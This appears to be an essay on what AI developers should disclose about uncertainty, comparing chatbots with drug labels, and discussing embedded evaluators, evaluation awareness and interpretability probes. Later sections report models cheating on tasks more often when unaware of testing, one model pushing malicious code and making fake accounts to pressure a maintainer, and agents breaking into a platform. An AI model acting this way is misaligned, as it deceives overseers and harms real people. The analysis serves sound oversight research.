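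Manson and O'Neill argue that people trust sensibly when they have evidence that someone is honest and competent. In specialised work, few people can gather that evidence themselves, so independent experts have to hold the professionals to account and report their findings in terms others can follow. Publishing documents is not a substitute, because a document can sit on a website for years without any competent person reading it. Kim and Routledge drew on O'Neill's work to argue that companies owe explanations to the people they affect, but her work with Manson also supports giving much of the explanation to someone better able to check it.

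### What patients and chatbot users understand

Tam and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of how well people understood the trials they had agreed to join. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 67% understood its risks and side effects. Only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over 30 years.

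The studies measured understanding in different ways, so the percentages are rough. The studies also show that most participants understood a good deal, more than Ben-Shahar's verdict would suggest. But they had staff to explain the trial and answer their questions, while a chatbot user usually has only a line of small print.

Many users also start with a false idea of what a chatbot does. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked about 2,300 American adults what happens when someone asks a chatbot like ChatGPT a question. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a person writes the answer. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it predicts which words should come next. The most common mistake is understandable, because some chatbots do search the web before they reply. But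 someone who imagines a database will take "can make mistakes" to mean that an entry might be out of date, and won't expect the chatbot to invent an answer.

People also tend not to check AI output. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

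### What people do when they hear about uncertainty

Experiments show that people respond to admissions of uncertainty, so there may be some point in making them, though the response is not always useful.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the figures given alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that they were uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This offers some reassurance to developers who fear that honesty will lose them their customers' trust. However, an admission such as "we do not know how the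 model reached this answer" is harder to absorb than a numerical range, because it does not show how large the doubt is.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a chatbot. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, they had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom had help from what appeared to be an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some participants still followed wrong answers that included expressions of doubt.

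Other results are less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer reasoning and estimation questions alone, then showed them a model's advice and let them answer again. They tested ways of discouraging blind trust in the advice, including a disclaimer. People followed bad advice less often, but they generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the model. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, and that longer explanations raise their confidence even when the answers are no more accurate.

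So the claim that users cannot use the information is too strong. They can use a warning that a particular answer may be wrong, provided that such warnings appear mainly when the answer is likely to be wrong. A disclaimer shown with every answer makes people more wary of good and bad answers alike.

### Asking developers to write for patients

Somebody has to put the information into words that users can follow, and developers may not be good at this. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, gave the task to 194 graduate students on a software engineering course, most of whom had worked or interned in the field. Each student spent about eight hours on it.

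The students had to explain a hypothetical device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device uses a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 to 4. The students wrote a general explanation of the device, such as a handbook for the nurses or volunteers using it, and an explanation of an individual result, such as a handout for the patient.

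In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy to follow. Some got a single sentence on clear documentation and others got a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose also varied. These differences had almost no effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 70 students the detailed policy and graded them on compliance. Compliance rose for most requirements, but quality hardly improved. The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions across both experiments would probably baffle anyone without expertise in machine learning.

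Almost every explanation of an individual result included a picture of the eye with areas marked as important to the model, and nearly half of these explanations did not say what the marks meant. One student printed the importance scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four of the explanations for patients met the policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level, which suits a pupil of about 13. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

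grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text can easily pass this test without being clear. "The kappa was high" has four words and five syllables, so it scores 0.7, a level for six-year-olds. But few patients know that kappa measures agreement, here between the device's grades and the correct ones. Nearly all the students failed to meet even this standard, which shows how far they were from writing for patients.

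A few students did well. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight and advised them to see an eye specialist urgently. This explanation resembles what doctors tell patients. The student didn't mention pixels and could write it without knowing how the model worked.

These were students without access to doctors or professional designers. A medical device company would normally have both, but many AI products come from small teams with neither. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients. Nahar and colleagues report, from earlier studies and their own research, that users tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it.

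### Examiners inside the companies

In 2026, developers began giving such third parties access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

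Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto their reports.

The argument for letting examiners work inside the company is that outsiders can learn little from the finished model. Examiners used to receive a model shortly before its release and test its behaviour. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which itself evaluates models, argues that the worst failures may happen earlier, while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into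 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can discover by questioning the model.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment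 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

### What METR found

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before its staff moved in, and its reviews show what a skilled reader can do with a disclosure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

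Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and began before the company offered employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on their view that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

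That is a useful finding, and ordinary users could hardly have reached it. But it will not stay reassuring for long, because it depends on models' limited abilities and weakens as models become more capable.

By November METR had seen much more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public report had told readers that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have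 been more informative than "less than two". The published wording was accurate, but only someone who had seen the private figures could tell how much it left out.

### What the public cannot see

The November work also shows the main weakness of relying on examiners, which is that readers may have to take their judgement largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. But readers could not examine the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged was open to several interpretations.

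Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this a few weeks earlier in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that examiners should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous examiner from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly ones. She also thinks there is not yet much to audit in the usual sense, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike accountants, who check a company's books against agreed rules, METR's staff have to work out what would count as evidence while they look for it.

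Developers also help decide what examiners look at. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. However, Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers who don't know which questions an examiner could not pursue may take its silence on them as reassurance.

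A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

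METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since it has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, but they can still order a bank to change what it does. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, and its influence comes from what it publishes, so every redaction reduces that influence.

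### Consenting for somebody else

Suppose these problems were solved, and examiners with full access and legal powers studied the chatbot that answered the question about two medicines. They could find out how often it gives dangerous answers, but not whether the person should accept that risk.

By the earlier calculation, someone with a pharmacist nearby should check with them if more than one answer in 4,000 is dangerous, but someone who lives an hour away should do so only if more than one in 400 is. If the examiners found that one answer in 1,000 was dangerous, the first person should check and the second could reasonably follow the chatbot. A single verdict for everyone would mislead the first person if it was "safe enough" and send the second on a needless journey if it was "unsafe". Both need the figure, or at least advice that takes account of how easily they can check.

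Defenders of examination can reply that people routinely accept collective decisions about risk. Drivers don't individually consent to the strength of a bridge, and they would gain little from reading the engineers' calculations. This reply is convincing for dangers that fall on everyone, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A user cannot avoid that danger by closing the chatbot and can do little with information about it except as a voter or customer, so examiners are the better audience for the details. The medicines are different because a person can still act on the risk before taking them.

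The examiners now inside the companies are mostly studying the first kind of danger. OpenAI asked its assessors to look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophes. Their work could be excellent without showing whether the chatbot knows which medicines are dangerous together. If a developer advertises that independent experts have examined its model, users could easily assume that they checked this too. The developer should say what the examiners looked for and, if nobody has examined the model's answers about combining medicines, tell anyone who asks it about that.

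## Whether a developer owes what a drug maker owes

A developer supplies the same model to millions of people it rarely meets, often through a deployer, so it resembles a drug company more than a doctor. American law has for decades required drug companies to state on their labels what they do not know, including how a drug works. Developers could copy that practice, but a language model differs from a drug in ways that change what its maker should disclose.

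### What a drug label must contain

The label of an American prescription drug is a technical document written mainly for doctors and pharmacists. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) fixes the order of its sections. Any boxed warning about death or serious injury comes first, followed by the drug's uses and dose. Much later, in section 12.1, the company must summarise the drug's established mechanism of action in humans "at various levels (e.g., receptor, membrane, tissue, organ, whole body)". If nobody knows the mechanism, the section "must contain a statement about the lack of information".

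Listing the levels lets a company report partial knowledge. It may know which receptor (a molecule on a cell) a drug binds to without knowing how this relieves symptoms. The word "established" also discourages the company from filling the gap with a theory it favours. A developer using the same form could complete the lowest level, since it knows all the model's arithmetic. It could also complete much of the highest, since it has measured the model's behaviour, but it would have to leave most of the middle blank.

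Companies must admit other gaps too. If they lack good evidence about children, the label must normally state that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established". If their trials included too few people over 65 to show whether older patients respond differently, they must say so. eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, the rule for older drugs, was still in force in June 2026. It has the same requirement about unknown mechanisms, and it also requires companies to say when they do not know whether a drug passes into breast milk.

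But the rules do not require companies to speculate. The section on when not to use a drug must list "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". A company therefore has to disclose the limits of its evidence, but not every harm it can imagine. This is a good way to keep a statement about what the company does not know from becoming a warning about everything.

The label also opens with a short summary that covers uses, doses and the main warnings but has no entry for the drug's mechanism. Regulators evidently thought that doctors short of time did not need it.

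### Lithium's label

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a lithium label that covers the drug's mechanism in one sentence: "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown."

The rest of the label covers what doctors do know. Poisoning can begin at a blood lithium level of 1.5 milliequivalents per litre, close to the level that treats the illness. Above 3 milliequivalents per litre, patients may have seizures, fall into a coma or suffer irreversible brain damage. Doctors should test the thyroid before treatment, after three months, and then every six to twelve months.

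The person with the two medicines might be taking lithium and ibuprofen. Ibuprofen belongs to a group of painkillers that reduce blood flow through the kidneys, so lithium leaves the body more slowly and can build up. The label explains this and advises doctors to measure lithium levels more often. The company can explain why the combination is dangerous even though it cannot explain how lithium steadies mood.

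A developer that told users only that the mechanism is unknown would be copying the least useful part of the drug's label. Doctors can accept not knowing how the drug works because they can use a blood test to detect when a patient is approaching a poisonous dose. Chatbot users have no comparably reliable way to detect when a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

Another lithium label, revised in 2019 and reproduced by the database DrugCentral, states that lithium changes how sodium moves through nerve and muscle cells, but that its specific mechanism in mania is unknown. This label is a better example for developers, who also have partial findings to report.

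### Warnings before proof

A drug company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the link. It must also list the change at the front of the label for at least a year, so that doctors who already know the drug will notice.

Developers could follow the same rule without any progress in interpretability. Suppose users' complaints suggest that a chatbot confuses two medicines with similar names. The developer may need months to find the cause in the network, or may never find it, but it can still warn people who ask about those medicines. Similarly, a drug company must warn doctors about liver damage before anyone knows how the drug causes it.

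A regulator's approval does not end a drug maker's duty to warn. Diana Levine lost her forearm after clinic staff injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. She claimed the label's warning was too weak, and Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from her claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court disagreed and held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. By the same reasoning, a favourable report from METR would not relieve Anthropic of the duty to warn users about a fault it discovered later.

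### Whom the maker must warn

The makers of most products must warn the people who use them. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices must instead warn the doctor, under what American lawyers call the learned intermediary doctrine. Justice Groban (2024), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, gave these reasons for the rule. A doctor can understand technical warnings and weigh them against a particular patient's needs, and has a separate duty to tell the patient what matters. Patients who received the warnings directly might misjudge them and refuse a treatment that could save their lives.

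A drug maker does not have to warn doctors about speculative or negligible risks, or about risks they already know. Under California's rule of strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, it must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Not knowing about a risk is therefore a defence only if nobody could have known about it then. An AI developer held to this standard could not excuse a failure to warn by saying that it had never run an ordinary test.

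Drug makers sometimes have to warn patients directly. Since 1970 the FDA has required a leaflet for women who take the contraceptive pill. Most of them are healthy, choose the pill themselves and may see a doctor about it only once a year. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking the pill for about three years. Her leaflet mentioned blood clots that could be fatal but did not use the word "stroke". In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the manufacturer had to warn users as well as doctors, and that a jury could find this leaflet inadequate. American courts have also required direct warnings about vaccines given at mass clinics, where no doctor considered each person's case.

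Patients now receive leaflets with some other drugs too. The *Lithium Prescribing Information* (2023), for example, refers doctors to a Medication Guide, a leaflet that pharmacists give to patients. Legislators and regulators have thus gradually moved away from the idea that drug makers need to inform only doctors.

### Himes v. Somatics

Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the head to cause a seizure. She says he warned her only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn Fidaleo of these risks.

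Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. A federal trial judge ruled for Somatics on that ground, without deciding whether the device had injured Himes. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether she had to show that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's decision.

The judges held that she did not, and that she could succeed by showing that Fidaleo would have passed on the warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even against his advice. They rejected her argument that, because Somatics had not warned her doctor, it had to warn her directly. In August 2024 the appeals court set aside the ruling for Somatics and sent her claims back to the trial judge, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy.

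Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, complained that the decision will lead to "outright speculation". Jurors must indeed imagine how a hypothetical patient would have responded to a warning that nobody gave. But under the alternative rule, a warning would have no legal relevance whenever the doctor would have ignored it, even though the patient bears the risk and has the right to refuse.

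Himes sued the maker of an electroconvulsive therapy device over harms that she thinks it should have disclosed. Doctors do not fully understand how the therapy works, but she did not sue over that.

### Developer, deployer and user

If a developer is like a drug company, the deployer is like the doctor and the user is like the patient. This comparison fits some services well, such as a chatbot that a hospital builds for its patients on a developer's model. The hospital's pharmacists can test the chatbot on the medicines the hospital prescribes, block questions it answers badly and tell patients when to call. The developer should give the hospital the technical information, including known failures and tests the developer has not run, and the hospital should tell patients what they need to know.

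Many deployers are much less like doctors. A small travel agency that adds a chatbot to its website may be unable to interpret a system card. It does not know its customers' medical histories and has no professional duty to put their interests first. Even an expert may not read what the maker sends. Somatics' lawyer claimed that Himes's doctor had never read the company's materials, and the California judges left open what would follow if that were true. A developer should therefore rely on a deployer to warn users only if it has good reason to think the deployer can understand the warning and will pass it on.

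Himes also matters for deployers who would have ignored a warning. A hospital might say that it would have used the model whatever the developer disclosed, but disclosure could still have led its patients to decide differently.

When a person asks a developer's own chatbot about two medicines, the developer has no learned intermediary to warn instead. The case for warning users directly is therefore at least as strong as it is for the contraceptive pill, which a woman usually cannot get without seeing a professional.

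Medicines that Americans buy without a prescription are a closer comparison. Their labels must use words that ordinary people, including those who read poorly, are likely to understand. They list the drug's purpose, uses, warnings and directions, but not its mechanism. A packet of ibuprofen carries an instruction to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it with any other drug. This suggests that developers should put the details of what they do not understand in the system card, where experts will look for them, and that users mainly need to know when to ask someone else. Developers should also briefly correct the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers.

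### Selling information

A developer could object that it sells information, which the law treats differently from a drug. In the late 1980s, two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product subject to strict liability, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas.

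The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot's answer about medicines is text, like a page of the encyclopedia, but the developer's software produces it on request for one person's circumstances. American courts have not settled whether to treat a chatbot more like the encyclopedia or the charts. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI over a teenage user's death to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas expressed in it.

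The publisher's case is a good reason not to make developers guarantee every answer, but a weaker reason to let them keep quiet about what they know. A publisher that has only printed an author's work may know nothing about mushrooms, whereas a developer has tested its own model and knows which subjects the tests left out.

### Approval before sale

The FDA approves a drug only after its maker has shown that it works, normally through controlled trials, and the label may list only uses that have such support. Doctors accept lithium despite its unknown mechanism because regulators have examined the evidence that it works and the measures for keeping it safe. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots without comparable approval, so lithium is a weak precedent for selling AI that nobody understands.

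The lack of approval strengthens the developer's duty to disclose, since users have less other protection, but it also makes disclosure less adequate on its own. A developer can honestly say that nobody knows how a model works and still leave users with no evidence that the model is good enough for what they want to do.

Requiring drug-style approval for a chatbot that suggests recipes would be excessive, so the comparison with drug makers is strongest for uses that can seriously hurt someone.

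### Uses and doses

A drug has a defined purpose. The 2018 lithium label covers bipolar disorder in patients aged seven and over, and the regulations forbid a company to suggest other uses elsewhere on the label. The label must also state a recommended dose and, where appropriate, an upper limit beyond which nobody has established that the drug is safe. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined list of uses, because the developer invites people to ask about almost anything.

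This difference weakens part of the duty, because a developer cannot reasonably test for, or warn about, the hazards of every possible question. But drug law also covers uses the maker did not plan. American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that are not on its label, and if they commonly do so and the use carries a significant risk, the FDA can require a specific warning. If many people wrongly believe that a drug works for some condition, the agency can require the label to state that evidence is lacking.

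Developers are well placed to apply that approach because they can see from their own records what people use a chatbot for. A developer that sees many questions about combining medicines should test the model on them or admit that it has not. Saying that the chatbot is not intended for medical advice would not be enough if the developer knows people use it for that and lets it answer.

Chatbots may have something like a maximum dose. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A developer that has tested only short conversations can tell users who have been chatting for hours that it has not tested conversations that long.

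### A product that changes

A 300-milligram tablet of lithium carbonate contains the same active substance this year as last year, so doctors can keep learning from earlier patients. Part of the evidence about a chatbot goes out of date whenever the developer replaces the model. Even with the same model, the answers may change if the deployer changes the chatbot's instructions or connects it to a new source of information.

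Frequent model changes make long trials harder to run, but the developer chooses when to replace a model. If the developer replaces a model before anyone can learn much about it, the developer should disclose how little experience anyone has with the new one.

Developers can also correct mistakes more easily than drug companies can. A developer can change its chatbot for everyone overnight and put a warning in the next answer, while a drug company cannot alter tablets it has already sold and may struggle to reach the people who bought them. The duty to revise warnings should therefore be stricter for developers than for drug companies.

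Developers also have an advantage over drug makers in measuring how often failures occur, because they know how many conversations took place. For many of the side effects in adults listed on the lithium label, nobody can reliably estimate the frequency, because people reported them voluntarily and nobody knows how many patients were taking the drug. However, a developer usually cannot see whether someone took the tablets after a conversation and became ill, so it still needs a way for users, doctors and pharmacists to report harm.

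### Failures that repeat

A model's failures are more closely linked than a drug's, because the same weights produce the answers for everyone. One patient's bad reaction to a drug usually does not make the next patient's more likely, but if a chatbot is wrong about taking ibuprofen with lithium, it may give the same wrong answer to thousands of people.

Suppose users ask equally often about 1,000 pairs of medicines. The chatbot always gives a dangerous answer about one pair and never about the others, so its average rate of dangerous answers is one in 1,000. A tester who draws 3,000 questions at random has about a 5% chance of missing the bad pair:

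0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a chatbot always gives a dangerous answer about one of 1,000 pairs, a tester who asks once about each pair is certain to find it. If the chatbot instead gave dangerous answers at random, with a 1-in-1,000 chance on each question whatever the pair, the same tester would see none about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real chatbots fall between these cases, since their answers can change with the wording of a question.

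If failures repeat, the average of one in 1,000 misleads users. It overstates the danger for most of them and badly understates it for people who take the bad pair. Those people may not discover the mistake by asking again or by trying another company's service that runs on the same model. Two doctors can also share a mistaken belief, but a second doctor at least has a separate memory and training.

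Drugs can also fail in linked ways, as when a factory contaminates a whole batch. Makers then recall the batch because they know who is at risk. Developers whose models fail repeatedly have a similar duty to warn everyone who asks about the affected pair. Deployers should also name the model they use, so that people seeking a second opinion can avoid consulting the same model twice.

### A product that reacts to being tested

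In drug trials, researchers hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because patients sometimes behave differently in a trial. A drug such as lithium acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may not. Testers may therefore need to hide the test from the model, which is becoming difficult.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

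A model might suspect that it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out how often the suspicion matters, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its own automated audits, looking for cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

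A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the same forum, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It also did not test whether the model can recognise a test without being told.

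Even so, it is possible to work out how much evaluation awareness could weaken a clean test record. Suppose a model fails at rate *p* in ordinary use, but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which it does in a share *a* of tests and never in ordinary use. Testers will see failures at the lower rate of (1 − *a*)*p*. If they see none in *n* tests, the upper bound on *p* is no longer the 3/*n* given by the rule of three. It becomes

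*p* ≈ 3/[*n*(1 − *a*)]

With 3,000 clean tests and no evaluation awareness, the bound is one in 1,000. It rises to about one in 570 if *a* is 43%, and to one in 40 if *a* is 96%. These figures are pessimistic because models do not always behave perfectly when they suspect a test, and they may suspect one in ordinary use and behave better there too. But nobody can calculate a reliable bound without measuring how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and cheema wants Anthropic to publish that measurement.

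Reading the chain of thought will not always show whether a model has recognised a test. The LessWrong review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a model that appeared to recognise one with no trace of this in its reasoning text. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding such recognition.

A bad test result is still informative when the model seems to believe that nothing in the test is real, because a model that wrongly believes this can hurt real people. During a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to AISI (2026). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. They recommend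 treating misconduct in such cases as important evidence.

Good results are harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the repeated tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A drug company that saw fewer side effects in its latest trial would not face this question, because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested.

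Car regulation offers a precedent outside medicine. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators have since added tests on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas AI developers did not design their models to recognise tests. But in both cases laboratory results can mislead buyers, and the remedy is to measure what the product does in ordinary use.

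A model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested, and this strengthens the developer's duty. A developer that advertises good results on tests of honesty or obedience should disclose any sign that the model recognised those tests, and should report how it behaves in actual use.

The problem is smaller for questions of fact. If a model has not learned that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, suspecting a test will not teach it this, although it might make the model more cautious. Tests can therefore still give the person with the two medicines useful evidence of how often the chatbot is right. They are weaker evidence that it will admit when it has not checked a source, because a model that can tell the truth may do so more often when it thinks it is being tested.

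## How much of a model interpretability can explain today

Developers can also look inside the model, using several kinds of tool that interpretability researchers have built to make sense of the numbers there. What a developer can honestly tell users depends on what these tools show, which differs considerably from one kind to another.

Most interpretability methods start from activations, the numbers a network produces as it processes a text. For each word or piece of a word, every layer (one stage of the computation) produces a list of several thousand activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, *h*, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space.

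### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one concept researchers have chosen in advance. To find out whether a model registers that a question is about combining medicines, they would collect some questions that are and some that aren't, run them all through the model and save *h* from one layer. They would then adjust a list of weights, *w*, and a single number, *b*, until

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

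came out close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. After that, the probe takes in the activations from a new question and gives out one probability. It costs very little to run because the model has already done nearly all the arithmetic.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 on a harder concept, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes for Gemma 2 on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples of different kinds. Some harmful test requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to repeat it in capitals. The probes performed almost perfectly even on these.

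A very accurate probe can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, it will flag about 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. A developer could use such a probe to decide which conversations deserve a slower check, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse a user.

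A probe can find only the concepts it was trained to find. It can show that a network contains some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect that the model represents a user's kidney disease even if the disease had no effect on the answer about two medicines. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

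### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody had named beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in the activations *h* and splits them into nameable features. Its first half converts *h* into a much longer list, *f*, in which almost every entry is zero. Its second half uses *f* to build a copy of the original, *ĥ*. In a common design, training minimises

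‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the entries in *f*)

The first part measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is a penalty that keeps most entries in *f* at zero, and *λ* sets its strength. Each entry is a feature. To name a feature, researchers gather the passages in which it is strongest and ask a language model what those passages have in common. The output is a short list of named features and their strengths for each word the model reads.

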